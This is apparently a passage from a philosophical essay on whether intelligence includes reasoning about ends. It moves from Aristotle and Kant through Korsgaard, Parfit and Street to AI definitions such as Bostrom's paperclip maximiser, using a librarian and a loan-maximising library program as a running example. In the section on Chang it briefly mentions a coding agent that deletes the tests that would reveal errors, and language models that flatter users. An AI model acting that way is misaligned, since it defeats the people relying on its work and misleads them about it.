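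Many scholars have accepted Wiggins's reading. Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, explains why it attracts them. Aristotle thought that happiness consists of many goods, such as health, friendship and virtue, so a person who deliberates about these seems to be deliberating about her ultimate end. On this reading, he also does not imply that ends are irrational. Cammack rejects the reading. She argues that if "things toward the end" include the question of what the end is, then "deliberating about the end" has no meaning of its own, and a distinction that Aristotle repeated many times is lost. She also notes that in his own inquiries into happiness he used verbs meaning "consider", "examine" and "define", never the verb for "deliberate".

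Her own explanation is that Aristotle saw deliberation as only one branch of reasoning, confined to practical matters within a person's power. People do not deliberate about the solstices, because they cannot change them. They do not deliberate about their ends either, because nature supplies those, and human nature includes language and political life. But they can still reason about ends, by using the intellect to apprehend an end and say what it is.

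A defender of Wiggins can answer that the distinction between an end and what is toward it may shift with the occasion. The doctor holds health fixed while she works out what health would be for this patient, but on another day she might ask how much health matters to him. Cammack doubts that this helps, since Aristotle insisted that deliberation comes to a stop, and her evidence from his choice of verbs is hard to explain away. Both readings give the intellect work to do on ends, which is the main point for the question about intelligence, but they differ over how much freedom it has. On Wiggins's reading, a person can settle what her happiness will consist in, while on Cammack's she comes to understand an end that nature has already given her.

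Cammack's version is harder to apply to a machine, because nobody knows what the natural end of a library program would be. Aristotle said that what is good differs for human beings and for fish, and he reported that people call some animals practically wise for showing foresight about their own lives. A practically wise program, in this sense, would be wise about its own good, if it had one, and that good need not include serving the town's readers.

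Aurel Kolnai, a Hungarian-born philosopher, had been less concerned to rescue Aristotle. In his 1962 paper "Deliberation is of Ends", he argued that Aristotle's sentence was nearly the reverse of the truth. In his view, once an end is fixed, finding the most efficient means is a technical problem, and a person needs information to solve it. She deliberates when the most efficient means would damage something else she cares about, and she is then weighing one end against another. If the librarian only wanted to know which loan period produces the most loans, she could look it up. She has to deliberate when she learns that the answer is one week and that slow readers will suffer.

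Even if deliberation holds the end fixed, it may not be the neutral search Hume described. Callard, writing on Aristotle's comparison with geometry, observes that a geometer has to construct a square inside a circle by following the rules, and that a drawing which merely looks like a square does not count. Aristotle's deliberator likewise has to reach health or wealth in a way that keeps it good for her. The librarian could fill the children's room by persuading the council to lock the playground, but she would not have achieved what she wanted, and seeing this takes some grasp of why a full room was worth having. Callard concludes that deliberation, as Aristotle understood it, depends on the deliberator's ethical character.

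### Specifying what a good library is

Henry Richardson developed Wiggins's idea into a general theory of practical reasoning that did not rest on what Aristotle meant. He used "specification" to mean making a vague end definite by deciding what it consists in. In *Ends in deliberation* (1994), a chapter of his book *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*, he tried to answer the objection that ends only frame deliberation and are never its subject. He also recognized that people's many ends conflict, so there is a real question about which should give way. In his earlier dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, he asked how a person can avoid specifying her end arbitrarily, which any such theory has to explain.

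He answered that she tests each specification against her other ends. Suppose the council has asked for a good library without mentioning loans. The librarian cannot yet look for means, because she does not know what end they should serve. She might start with the idea that a good library lends many books. When she plans for that, she finds that she would have to close the reading room used by pensioners and by children doing homework. She cares about both groups, so she rejects the idea, or at least stops treating it as complete.

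She then tries the idea that a good library has the best collection the town can afford. This would protect the local histories, but it would spend most of the budget on books that four people a year will open, and one of her ends is to avoid wasting public money. Her third attempt is that a good library is a place where anyone in the town can read and learn without paying. She would keep the reading room, and also most of the thrillers, since plenty of people read nothing else. But people who work all day can't come before six, so she finds to her surprise that the library she has been proud of for years is not a good one by her own account, and that she will have to open it in the evenings.

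Her other ends may change as well. She has always wanted a quiet building, but a place where anyone can learn has to admit children who are learning to read aloud. She decides that quiet means quiet in one room, or until the schools close. So the ends she used to judge the candidates became more definite along with the end she was testing.

Lending many books and giving everyone a place to read are different results, so she is not searching for causes or comparing how much of a single result each method produces. Her choice is limited, however, because a specification has to remain a version of the original end. A profitable café might suit all her other concerns, but it would replace the good library rather than specify it. The philosopher Daniel Russell (2014) reads Aristotle's practical wisdom in much this way, as a family of skills for finding what would be beneficial here and now. A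 person needs these skills to make an indeterminate end definite.

The American philosopher John Dewey argued in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) that thinking about means can also change ends. His example was Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork, in which a house burns down with pigs inside, the family tastes the meat, and people then burn down a house whenever they want more. They are right that the fires produce pork. Dewey thought their mistake was to value the pork the same regardless of what they destroyed to get it. He called a foreseen result that guides someone's actions an "end-in-view", and thought a sensible person revises it as she learns what achieving it requires. The librarian might want to stay open until midnight, learn that this would use up half her staff budget, and come to want two late evenings a week instead.

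A Humean can say that she still wants to open until midnight and has only found that she wants other things more. Dewey would answer that a want formed without knowing what it would require her to give up was a wish and not yet an end. Aristotle similarly said that people can wish for impossible things, such as immortality, but cannot choose them. Dewey's argument seems right about most of the ends that people plan for. It is less clear that it applies to final goals, because what a means uses up counts against it only for someone who values what is lost. For example, the pork eaters can see their mistake because they also want somewhere to live.

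### Whether specification is means-reasoning under another name

The same reply applies to Richardson. At every step the librarian appealed to something she already wanted, and a Humean such as Williams would agree that people deliberate in this way. In *Instrumentalism*, Fehige (2001) made the position more flexible still by pointing out that the plausibility of instrumentalism, his name for the Humean view of ends, depends on what one counts as an end. On his account, roughly, a thing is dear to a person if fully picturing it would please her. If so, when the librarian pictured the library without its reading room, she discovered what had been dear to her all along, and her thinking served her existing ends throughout.

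This reply depends on a demanding notion of an end. If a person's ends are what would please her on full reflection, she may need years of reflection to discover them. An agent that could pursue a stated target brilliantly, but could not discover its ends in this way, would often fail to achieve them in Fehige's sense. So his account, like Williams's, gives even an instrumentalist reason to think that the ability to hit stated targets is only part of intelligence.

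But specification does not by itself show that an end can be mistaken. Two librarians could start with the same vague end, test their answers against other ends that they don't share, and plan different libraries. Richardson can say that both reasoned well, but he needs a further premise, such as Aristotle's belief that there are facts about the good life, to say that one of them is wrong.

The method also needs a vague end to work on, and a reward of one point per loan is not vague. If the council instead told a program in ordinary words to make the library better, the program would first have to work out what would count as better. Instrumental definitions are most obviously incomplete when applied to instructions like that.

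### Whether character or reason sets the goal

Another of Aristotle's remarks seems to conflict with the view that intelligence includes working out what is worth pursuing. "Virtue makes us aim at the right mark," he wrote, and practical wisdom makes us take the right means. Virtue here is excellence of character, acquired through upbringing and practice. In *Virtue Makes the Goal Right* (2011), Jessica Moss took this literally. She argued that character belongs to the non-rational part of the soul, and that this part sets the goal. On this view, a child brought up to share comes to enjoy sharing, so sharing begins to look good to her and becomes her end. Practical wisdom then determines what that end requires in her situation.

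If Moss is right, Aristotle is closer to Hume than most of his modern admirers would like. We still need reason to work out what generosity requires today, which may take as much thought as the librarian's problem did. But we do not discover through reason that generosity is worth having. Unlike Hume, Moss's Aristotle holds that the goal can be right or wrong, so a badly brought up person has made an error. But the person's training caused the error, and more intelligence would not have prevented it.

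Moss's opponents reply that habituation is itself partly intellectual. Richard Sorabji wrote that it "is not a mindless process", because the learner has to assess each situation and see what it calls for. On his reading, when Aristotle says that virtue preserves a person's conception of the good life, he means that the right desires protect it from distortion, which doesn't imply that they produced it. Hämäläinen, in *Aristotle on the Cognition of Value*, defends the older view against Moss, arguing that people need the rational part of the soul to tell which ends are good. Müller, in *Aristotle on Virtue of Character and the Authority of Reason*, takes a position between them. He agrees that virtue of character is a state of the non-rational part, but thinks it consists in that part having the right relation to reason, which he describes as a love of practical wisdom.

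The text does not settle the matter. Aristotle says that excellence in deliberation concerns what conduces to the end "of which practical wisdom is the true apprehension". Wiggins took this to mean that practical wisdom apprehends the end, but the words can also mean that it apprehends what conduces to the end. The rationalists get better support from a passage about experience, where Aristotle says that particular facts are the starting-points for apprehending the end, and that the perception of them is *nous*, or intuitive reason. For example, a librarian might notice over several winters that the same old man arrives every morning when the doors open, reads one newspaper for three hours, and goes home when the sun has warmed his street. From him and a hundred others she comes to see what a library is for, without deducing it or merely growing fond of him. Moss can accept this story but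 attribute the librarian's insight to well-trained feeling, and it is hard to find a case that the two sides would have to describe differently.

Even if the rationalists are right about Aristotle, practical wisdom is hard to test for. Aristotle held that the end is evident only to the good person, and he treated the good person as the measure of what is good. A tester would therefore need to know already who was good, and people disagree about that. Legg and Hutter's measure cannot be calculated exactly, but it can be stated without a theory of the good life. This is a fair reason for researchers to study cleverness on its own, but not a reason to believe that there is nothing else to study.

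### Intellect and reason in *Antiqua et Nova*

The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas took from Aristotle the idea that the mind grasps some things without deducing them, and this idea now appears in official Catholic teaching about AI. *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's 2025 note on artificial and human intelligence, objects that AI researchers understand intelligence "functionally", assuming that the mind's activities break down into steps a machine can reproduce. Its example is the Turing test, in which a machine counts as intelligent if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human being's. According to the note, such a test judges a system by its responses, regardless of how it produces them.

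They contrast this with Aquinas's distinction between intellect (*intellectus*), the inward grasp of a truth, and reason (*ratio*), the step-by-step process of inquiry and argument. These are two ways one intelligence works, and the grasp comes first because an argument has to start from something. The note also describes human intelligence as open to the ultimate questions of life and oriented "toward the True and the Good". It counts following one's conscience as an exercise of intelligence, along with discerning with prudence (the traditional Latin name for Aristotle's practical wisdom). AI systems, by contrast, "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them".

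Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, said that most press coverage was about the note's calls for regulation, although much of the note is a reflection on what human beings are. The subject has stayed on the Vatican's agenda. Kowalczyk (2025), in *Humans and AI*, discusses the note together with Pope Leo XIV's stated intention to confront the challenge of new digital technologies.

Aquinas's distinction does not by itself show that intelligence includes reasoning about ends, because, as the Vatican quotes it, it concerns the grasp of truth. A Humean can agree that arguments need starting-points but deny that any of them are truths about what to pursue. The note connects truth to goodness through theology, holding that God made the human mind for both. A reader who does not share that belief would have to argue, as Aristotle did, that there is a good for human beings and that experience lets people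 see it.

The complaint about functional tests is also separate from the complaint about ends. An examiner could test by behaviour alone whether a system notices that loans are a poor measure of a library, and a definition of intelligence could consider a system's inner workings while ignoring its ends. When the note denies that AI can think or exercise moral discernment, it relies largely on what machines lack, such as a body, relationships and a personal history. Those may be good reasons to doubt that a program understands a library as the librarian does, but they do not show how well it could reason about what the library is for.

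## The Kantian and rationalist view: ends answer to reason

Aristotle's case against the instrumental view depends on there being a good life for human beings, so a reader who doubts that there is one can reject it. Immanuel Kant looked for a standard that did not depend on human nature. He thought the same requirements of reason applied to every rational being, human or not, and he tried to derive them from what it is to choose an action at all. Philosophers who follow him, and rationalists more generally, hold that a person's ends can be contrary to reason even when she makes no mistake about facts or means.

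### Setting an end and willing the means

In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant argued that other people can force someone to do things that serve an end but cannot force her to have the end, because "only I can make something my end". A council can order its librarian to raise the number of loans and dismiss her if she refuses. If she obeys only to keep her salary, her end is the salary. In *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard (1999) argues that Kant's reasoning also rules out ends that nature imposes. Hunger makes a person want food, but she still has to decide whether to eat.

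On this view, a reward function resembles what Kant called an inclination, which an agent finds in itself and may or may not act on, so it does not by itself give a program an end. AI researchers who speak of a program's "final goal" usually mean only that its behaviour is organised around some result, so they can accept Kant's point and keep using the term.

Kant also held, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), that whoever wills an end wills "the indispensably necessary means to it that are within his power", so far as reason governs what he does. He distinguished willing an end from wishing for it. A librarian may wish for a new wing for years without writing a letter about it. If she wills it, she has set herself to bring it about, and the idea of bringing it about includes using means. The qualification about reason matters because Kant thought people sometimes fail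 to will the means, and he believed that commands make sense only for beings who can disobey them.

The commands that follow from this principle are hypothetical imperatives, which have the form "if you will this, you must also will that". Kant thought there was also a categorical imperative, which binds people regardless of what they want. It requires them to act only on a maxim, or personal policy, that they could will everyone to follow as a law. He added that everyone has a duty to adopt two ends, their own perfection and the happiness of others.

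Most people find hypothetical imperatives much easier to accept than a categorical one. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* points out, if reason requires only that people take the means to their ends, they can ignore morality without being irrational when it does not serve those ends. In a paper accepted in 2025, Korsgaard still asks whether anyone is entitled to take hypothetical imperatives for granted while doubting the categorical one.

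### Korsgaard's argument that means are not enough

She had given her best-known answer in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997, reprinted 2008), where she argued that anyone who accepts the requirement to take the means has already accepted more than that. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Reason can require something of a person only if she could knowingly fail to do it.
2. Suppose a person's end were simply whatever she wanted most at the time. If she neglected the means, she would either have misjudged them or have stopped having the end. She could never knowingly fail to take the means to her ends.
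3. So if there is a requirement to take the means, having an end must be more than wanting something. It must be a commitment to bring the thing about, which can last when a stronger desire pulls the other way.
4. A person can hold herself to such a commitment only if she thinks the end worth pursuing. That she wanted it last week does not tell her to prefer last week's desire to today's.
5. So the requirement to take the means binds only someone who has reason to hold the end, and there must be principles about which ends to hold.
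6. So the requirement to take the means cannot be the whole of practical reason.

Suppose the librarian decides in January to catalogue the town's local histories by December, which will take one evening a week. One evening in June she goes swimming instead because she would rather swim. If her end is whatever she wants most, her end that evening is to swim, and she has taken excellent means to it. We can say she failed at something only if she was still bound by her earlier end of finishing the catalogue. Korsgaard thinks that end could bind her only if she had a reason to want the catalogue finished.

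In her lecture on egoism, Korsgaard supports the opening steps with the example of a toothache. If people always do what they see to be necessary for their ends, then telling someone with a toothache "you ought to see a dentist" only predicts what they would do if they understood their situation, like "he ought to be home by now". She adds that reliably predictable behaviour is not thereby rationally required. If people reliably cried and stamped their feet when criticised, nobody would conclude that they were rationally required to do so.

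This is a good argument against someone who believes that reason has authority only over means. It has less force against Finlay, who denies that reason requires people to take the means to their ends. He can accept that such a requirement would need rational ends to support it, deny that any ends are rational, and conclude that there is no such requirement.

Step 5 is the weakest because it moves from what a person thinks is worth pursuing, the subject of step 4, to what she actually has reason to pursue. The librarian may wrongly believe that the catalogue matters. She may also have a good reason to make it but no duty to, since nobody is required to catalogue local histories. Korsgaard nevertheless concluded in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that the instrumental principle "cannot stand alone" and needs principles directing people to adopt certain ends. Kant may not have agreed.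 *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* defends a reading of him on which instrumental norms can exist without moral ones.

Korsgaard also argues, without relying on step 5, that a requirement to satisfy one's desires as fully as possible adds a great deal to the requirement to take the means to one's ends. Economists often assume that reason imposes the first requirement and that it adds nothing to the second. But to get the most satisfaction overall, a person may have to suppress one of her strongest desires, and the instrumental principle does not require her to prefer greater overall satisfaction to that desire. Some economists answer that people do not really want whatever would reduce their overall satisfaction, so that an addict does not really want heroin. Korsgaard finds this "not only false but hilarious" as psychology, and she thinks the word "really" conceals a judgement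 about what it is rational to want. Decision theorists can avoid the objection, since their utilities only represent an agent's preferences and need not measure satisfaction.

### The reply that reason demands only consistency

Finlay uses the example of the stolen ring to deny that people ought always to take the means to their ends. Way denies it too in *Instrumental Rationality*, because the means may be "wicked or crazy". The ends themselves may also be foolish or wicked. Korsgaard would say that the requirement to take the means does not apply to such ends, because nobody has reason to hold them. The best reply to her explains these cases without appealing to any standard for ends.

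Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, describes people who decide, against their own better judgement, to buy a bottle of rum at midnight and track down the one shop in town that will sell it. They pursue the purchase intelligently even though they do not think it worthwhile. If they had decided to buy the rum but not bothered to find out which shop was open, they would have failed by the ordinary standard of means and ends. So the standard seems to apply to people who do not endorse their ends, contrary to step 4.

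Korsgaard suggests that people who give in to temptation treat the moment as an exception. Wallace thinks this does not help her. If they have decided the exception is permissible, they are no longer acting against their judgement. If they know it is not, they have chosen something without endorsing it.

Wallace adopts the philosopher John Broome's view that the requirement governs a combination of attitudes. Let E stand for intending an end, B for believing that a certain means is necessary, and M for intending the means. There are two ways to write the requirement:

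- If E and B, then you ought to M.
- You ought to make it the case that, if E and B, then M.

Under the first version, the rum buyers ought to go to the shop. Under the second, they ought only not to intend to have the rum while declining to get it, so they can comply by giving up that intention and going to bed. Logic works similarly for beliefs. Someone should not believe that the library is open on Sundays and that today is Sunday while refusing to believe that it is open today. But if she finds the door locked, she does better to give up one of the first two beliefs than to add the third.

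Wallace still has to explain why the bad combination is irrational if the person need not think the end good. He starts from the idea that a person cannot intend something she believes is impossible. Suppose the librarian intends to finish the catalogue, and so believes that she can. If she also believes that she can finish only if she intends to work in the evenings, and knows that she lacks this intention, her beliefs are inconsistent, whether the catalogue is valuable or useless. She could remove the inconsistency by mistakenly believing that she intends to work in the evenings, but Wallace thinks a moment's honest reflection would normally correct this mistake.

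Broome had tried to derive the requirement more directly from logic by treating an intention as a readiness to make a sentence true. Wallace objects with the example of driving to a class on a street covered in acorns. He can arrive on time only if he leaves by half past ten and crushes a lot of acorns, but he intends only to leave by then. So an explanation that treats everything necessary for an end alike will require people to intend too much. Wallace's own account depends on agents being able to tell what they intend, which may be true of people more often than of programs.

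The consistency reading has its own difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* calls symmetry. A person with an inconsistent combination can satisfy the requirement by intending the means, dropping the end, or ceasing to believe that the means is necessary. But if the librarian persuades herself in June that the catalogue will somehow get done without any evening work, she has hardly become more rational. Rules about evidence can explain what is wrong with that. It is less obvious what would be wrong with dropping the catalogue as soon as it becomes tedious. If she does this with every project, something seems to have gone wrong, and a follower of Korsgaard will say that she is ignoring her reasons for the projects. The other explanation is that people who plan need their intentions to be fairly stable, whatever they are for. Under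 a rule requiring this stability, giving up so easily would be a fault regardless of the merits of her projects.

On balance, the consistency reading seems better than Korsgaard's, mainly because of the rum buyers. On the consistency reading, reason requires that means and ends fit together, and an agent with terrible ends can fully meet that requirement.

### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard's deeper argument starts from what it is to will an action, rather than from the requirement to take the means. She compares the principles of reason to the grammar of English. Grammar both describes how people speak English and tells them how to speak it, so someone who ignores it entirely isn't speaking English at all. Korsgaard thinks that willing an action likewise consists in following certain principles. On the stronger version of her view, these include the categorical imperative, because it tells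 a person to give herself a law, which Korsgaard takes to be what self-determination is. Philosophers call this approach constitutivism because it bases the standards of action on what constitutes action.

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, objects that a person can ask why she should be an agent in that sense. Someone who moves a rook diagonally is not playing chess, but that does not give her a reason to play chess rather than a similar game in which rooks can also move diagonally. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", a being much like an agent but without whatever constitutes agency. It can agree that its movements do not count as actions and ask why that should matter to it. To answer, the constitutivist would need a reason to be an agent that does not itself come from what agency is.

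Constitutivists usually reply that nobody can ask from outside agency whether there is reason to be an agent, because asking this is deliberating about what to do, and only agents do that. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) finds the objection overrated on other grounds, arguing that both sides have misunderstood where the standards of agency get their authority. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues more simply that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody had a reason to be an agent.

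These replies may be enough for a person who raises the question, since she is already deliberating. They have less force against a system that never raises it. A program could predict events, make plans and carry them out without determining itself in Korsgaard's sense. Korsgaard could then say that the program did not really act, but its plans would be no less effective. So even if constitutivism succeeds, its conclusion applies only to agents of a certain kind, and we would still need an argument that a highly capable system must be of that kind.

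### The radios and the Tuesdays

Other rationalists argue from examples in which somebody has an end that seems to make no sense. In a 1993 essay, the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a state that disposed him to turn on every radio he saw. He has no further purpose in doing so, such as hearing music or the news or avoiding silence. Quinn could not see how this state gave him any reason, even a weak one, to turn on radios.

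Smith took a desire to be a state that the world must be made to fit. The radio man is in such a state, but it looks more like a tic than a purpose. Quinn concluded that people have reason to pursue what they see as good in some way, and that a mere tendency to pursue something does not give them a reason. A Humean can answer that most readers picture a man who is dismayed by his own behaviour. If he loved the click and glow of a radio coming on, he would seem eccentric, but few people would say he had no reason to turn radios on. Quinn could reply that the behaviour makes sense in this version because the man has something to enjoy.

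Either way, an instrumental definition could count the man as highly intelligent, because he could learn to pick locks and tell from the shape of an aerial which houses were worth entering.

Parfit imagined a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The man makes no factual mistake, since he knows that Tuesday's pain will hurt just as much and does not believe that some god wants him to suffer on Tuesdays. Parfit thought him irrational because the fact that agony will come on a Tuesday is no reason to care less about it.

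One could explain the fault by the principle that timing alone cannot matter. In the blog post *Temporal Neutrality* (2007), the philosopher Richard Chappell accepts this principle and considers Parfit's doubts about it. Parfit described a man, Proximus, who prefers great pain later to mild pain now and who also seems irrational. But nearly everyone is relieved when an operation is over, and would rather have had a long painful one yesterday than face a short one tomorrow. Anyone who uses the principle against the Tuesday man has to decide whether that relief is also a mistake.

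The philosopher Sharon Street replied to Parfit in a 2009 paper, "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference", by asking what the man is like when Tuesday comes. His attitude may change at midnight, so that he bitterly regrets arranging the operation. In that case, as Chappell reports in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street sees the man's earlier and later selves as at war, with the earlier ones plotting to make the Tuesday self suffer. Or he may still not mind on Tuesday, even though he has the sensation that would be agony on Monday. It is then doubtful whether he is in agony at all, at least in the sense that makes agony bad.

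Street thinks that a person's reasons depend on that person's own values, so a man whose attitudes were fully coherent would be very strange but need not be making any mistake. On her view, the case seems to show more than it does because readers do not imagine it fully. They assume that the man, like them, finds pain as dreadful on Tuesdays as on any other day, and they judge his Monday preferences on that assumption.

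Chappell proposes a third reading of the case, in which the man suffers on Tuesday exactly as anyone would and begs for it to stop, but even then judges that the suffering doesn't matter. His judgement would not change from day to day, so his views about what matters would not conflict, and he would be in real agony. Many people will feel that he is wrong about something. Street can point out that begging for the pain to stop is a way of caring about it, so his attitudes do conflict. To show that the mistake lies in what the man prefers rather than in how his attitudes fit together, Parfit needs a description of him on which he suffers fully and shows no conflict, and that is hard to give.

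### Form, content and the paperclip maker

This difference matters for nearly all the arguments above. A limit on the form of a person's ends governs how they must fit together, while a limit on their content governs what she must pursue or avoid. Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality* illustrates a fault of form with someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. We can see that these beliefs conflict without knowing anything about her cooking.

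The usual formal limits on ends are consistency, stability and generality. A consistent agent does not intend an end while refusing the means, or pursue two ends she knows are incompatible. A stable agent keeps her ends unless she has cause to revise them. Generality requires an agent to treat like cases alike, without arbitrary exceptions. Wallace's argument supports consistency. Korsgaard's argument, if it worked, would show that some ends are required, but not which ones. Cummiskey (2011) notes in *Korsgaard’s Rejection of Consequentialism* that the principles she defends concern the form of a maxim and are not substantive.

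Bostrom's best-known example of a strange final goal is a hard case for these formal limits. Suppose an agent's only end is to make as many paperclips as possible. The agent is consistent, because it has no other end to conflict with this one and it takes every means it can find. It is stable, because it never loses interest. It is also more general in its concerns than a mother who prefers her own children, because it values a paperclip equally on any day, in any place and from any factory. An agent that wanted paperclips on every day except Tuesday would do worse on these tests, even though it would be slightly less dangerous. So the formal limits do not seem to pick out what is wrong with wanting only paperclips.

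Kant's test of universal law is more demanding, because an agent must be able to will that everyone act on its maxim. People who make false promises fail the test, since they rely on others being honest. But the paperclip maker would want everyone to make paperclips. It would even accept being melted down for wire if this produced more paperclips than it could have made itself.

Quinn's argument comes closer to limiting which ends an agent can have reason to pursue. If the agent sees nothing good about paperclips and merely tends to make them, it has no more reason to make them than the radio man has to turn on radios. But it would still make them just as skilfully. If it does regard paperclips as good, Quinn needs a further argument to show that it is mistaken.

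Kant held that people must treat humanity, in themselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. A machine that used people as raw material would plainly violate this principle. On Korsgaard's reading, Kant argues that ends have value only because rational beings choose them. Anyone who treats her own ends as worth pursuing must therefore value her power to choose them, and must value the same power in everyone else. The paperclip maker could reject the first premise. It might hold that paperclips would be valuable even if nobody had ever chosen them, and that its own power of choice is valuable only as a means of making them.

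## The view that intelligence and wisdom are different things

Even if Aristotle or Kant was right that some ends are contrary to reason, it does not follow that the ability to judge ends must be called intelligence. A person can think it the most valuable ability anyone has and still call it wisdom or rationality. On this view, instrumental definitions are not wrong to leave out reasoning about ends, because they only name one ability.

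Physicists did something similar with the word "work". They define it as force multiplied by the distance something moves in the direction of the force, so a porter who stands for an hour holding a heavy trunk does no work on it. This definition is fair to porters because physicists don't claim that holding a trunk is easy. It would be unfair to use it as a reason not to pay them.

### Bostrom's reason for the label, and Armstrong's other word

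Bostrom allowed that an agent could be faultless at means-ends reasoning and still fall short of full rationality. He used "intelligence" in the narrower sense of means-ends reasoning because he thought this concept was the most relevant for predicting what different kinds of systems would do. Whether their behaviour is prudent or morally justified is a separate question, and he warned against overlooking systems that fail those standards but are still very powerful.

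This is a good reason as long as the system keeps its goal. To predict whether the library program will get rid of the chairs, a forecaster needs to know what the program maximises and how well it plans. But if the program might stop trying to maximise loans after thinking about that goal, the forecaster also needs to know how it reasons about ends. So Bostrom's purpose does not by itself justify ignoring the ability to reason about ends.

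An online forum essay, *The Domain of Orthogonality*, objects that an agent lacking part of rationality will also pursue some goals badly. If moral facts exist and influence how people behave, an agent that could not grasp them would predict people badly, and so would do poorly at any goal that depended on such predictions. The library program, for example, might close the reading room without foreseeing the protest. The program does seem to need to know what people think is wrong, but it could learn this the way an anthropologist learns the taboos of a religion she does not share, without deciding whether they are justified.

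Armstrong preferred the word "efficiency" but kept "intelligence" because the term was well established, and he told his readers to treat an "intelligent agent" and an "efficient agent" as the same thing. But his description of a human-level AI is broader than "efficiency" suggests. Such an AI must do any task at least as well as an average person, and his examples include composing ironic limericks and debating the proper role of religion in politics. Debating that role competently requires arguing about what a society should aim at. A machine that was efficient in Armstrong's sense could therefore reason about ends when asked to, even if it never applied that reasoning to its own goal.

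### A separate layer for wisdom

In *Architectural Wisdom*, the computer scientist Chang (2026) applies this distinction to the design of AI systems. He holds that intelligence means optimising within a given goal, whereas wisdom means questioning whether the goal should be optimised at all. He proposes a separate layer above the system's planner. Before the system acts, this layer makes explicit how far ahead the system is considering consequences, whose interests it is taking into account and which losses would be irreversible. It passes hard cases to people, who can also revise the system's values. In the library example, such a layer would check whether the program's plan had taken the pensioners' interests into account before any shelves went into the reading room.

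Chang considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent system would already be wise, since it would look far ahead and take account of other people in order to achieve its goals. He replies that optimising a fixed objective harder never gives a system the authority to question that objective. He also argues that if intelligence implied wisdom, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis would be false, and he holds that the thesis is true.

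The appeal to Bostrom is circular. His thesis is about skill with means, so someone who thinks that intelligence includes judging goals can accept it and still deny that this skill is all there is to intelligence.

Chang's opening examples don't clearly support him either. One is a patient who takes painkillers for a bad back and never looks for the cause. In another, someone tells a coding agent to clean up a project's code, and the agent deletes the tests that would have revealed errors. But the patient wanted a healthy back, and the programmer presumably wanted code that worked. In both cases, the failure was in serving an end that somebody already had, and better ordinary thinking would have helped.

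Chang's example of social media is stronger. A platform that optimises for the time people spend on it may end up promoting outrage, and getting better at holding attention would not correct this. He also argues that language models have become far more capable but still flatter users and invent facts. Inventing facts is a poor example, because it's a mistake about the world rather than about what to pursue. Chang admits that the boundary between intelligence and wisdom is not sharp but thinks engineers can still build them as separate parts.

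### Stanovich and Sternberg

The psychologist Keith Stanovich drew a similar line for human beings, using the philosopher Jon Elster's distinction between thin and broad theories of rationality. Under a thin theory, a person is rational if her actions fit her beliefs and desires, whatever those are. A broad theory also sets standards for the beliefs and desires themselves. In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), Stanovich argued that thin rationality was not enough, because evolution gave people some desires that help spread their genes but work against their own interests, and someone who never examined her desires could pursue these very efficiently.

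In *What Intelligence Tests Miss* (2009), Stanovich reserved the word "intelligence" for roughly what IQ tests measure, and did not want to extend it to the examination of desires. He thought that stretching the word to cover every good quality of mind would only add to the prestige of the tests, which do not measure the added qualities. He defined intelligence narrowly because he valued the rest of good thinking and wanted people to notice it under its own name.

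Stanovich defined intelligence more narrowly than Bostrom does. He counted much means-end reasoning as rationality instead, and he thought that people with high IQs often did it badly. Bostrom's concept of intelligence is therefore closer to Stanovich's thin rationality than to Stanovich's concept of intelligence.

Robert Sternberg, who defined intelligence as skill in achieving whatever you want in life, treated wisdom separately. In a 1998 paper, he described wisdom as using practical knowledge for a common good, balancing one's own interests against those of other people and the wider community over the short and long term. The librarian who doubled her loans would be intelligent by his definition if she wanted more loans, but she would not be wise unless she had also considered the people who used the reading room. He later argued that clever people are prone to a particular kind of foolishness,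 because success leads them to believe that they know everything and cannot be caught.

In *Adaptive Intelligence* (2021), however, Sternberg included concern for the common good in his account of intelligence itself. He has therefore drawn the line between intelligence and wisdom in two different places, which suggests that its position is partly a matter of choice.

### What a definition does to the things people build

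Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, agree that how to define intelligence is a choice and argue that the choice has consequences. They surveyed definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Many of these definitions assume what they call the instrumentality thesis, that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has. They point out that "intelligence" is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like "health". Calling someone intelligent is partly praise, so anyone who defines the word also decides what deserves that praise. Defining "work" in physics involves no such decision, because the physicists' term isn't used as praise.

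One proposal is that the ability to determine which goals are worth pursuing could itself count as a form of intelligence. Developers who accepted this might build agents that formed their own view of an assigned goal and could object to it. Developers who accept the instrumentality thesis are more likely to build agents that optimise their designers' goals and cannot question them. Which kind of agent is better depends on whether people want complete subservience or help deciding what to pursue.

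Some of their evidence that definitions shape what gets built comes from outside AI. Social scientists studying standard measures, such as grades of grain quality and university rankings, found that people reorganise their work around a measure once it becomes common. A definition of intelligence could plausibly affect researchers in the same way. But companies also have commercial reasons to build machines that do as they are told, and would probably do so under any definition. A narrow definition also doesn't stop anyone from building something that questions goals under another name, as Chang proposes. The word matters most when a company announces that it aims to create intelligence, because its researchers may then treat whatever the word leaves out as outside their job.

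Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also draw on Dewey, who called democracy "organized intelligence" because it brings conflicting interests into the open, where people can discuss and judge them. If the town council held a meeting where pensioners, parents and taxpayers argued about what the library was for, then on Dewey's view the town would be using its intelligence. A defender of the instrumental definition could call the meeting a sensible way to choose the librarian's goal, but she would have to say that the town began using its intelligence only after the meeting, which seems an odd way to describe a good discussion.

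### What people expect of an intelligent machine

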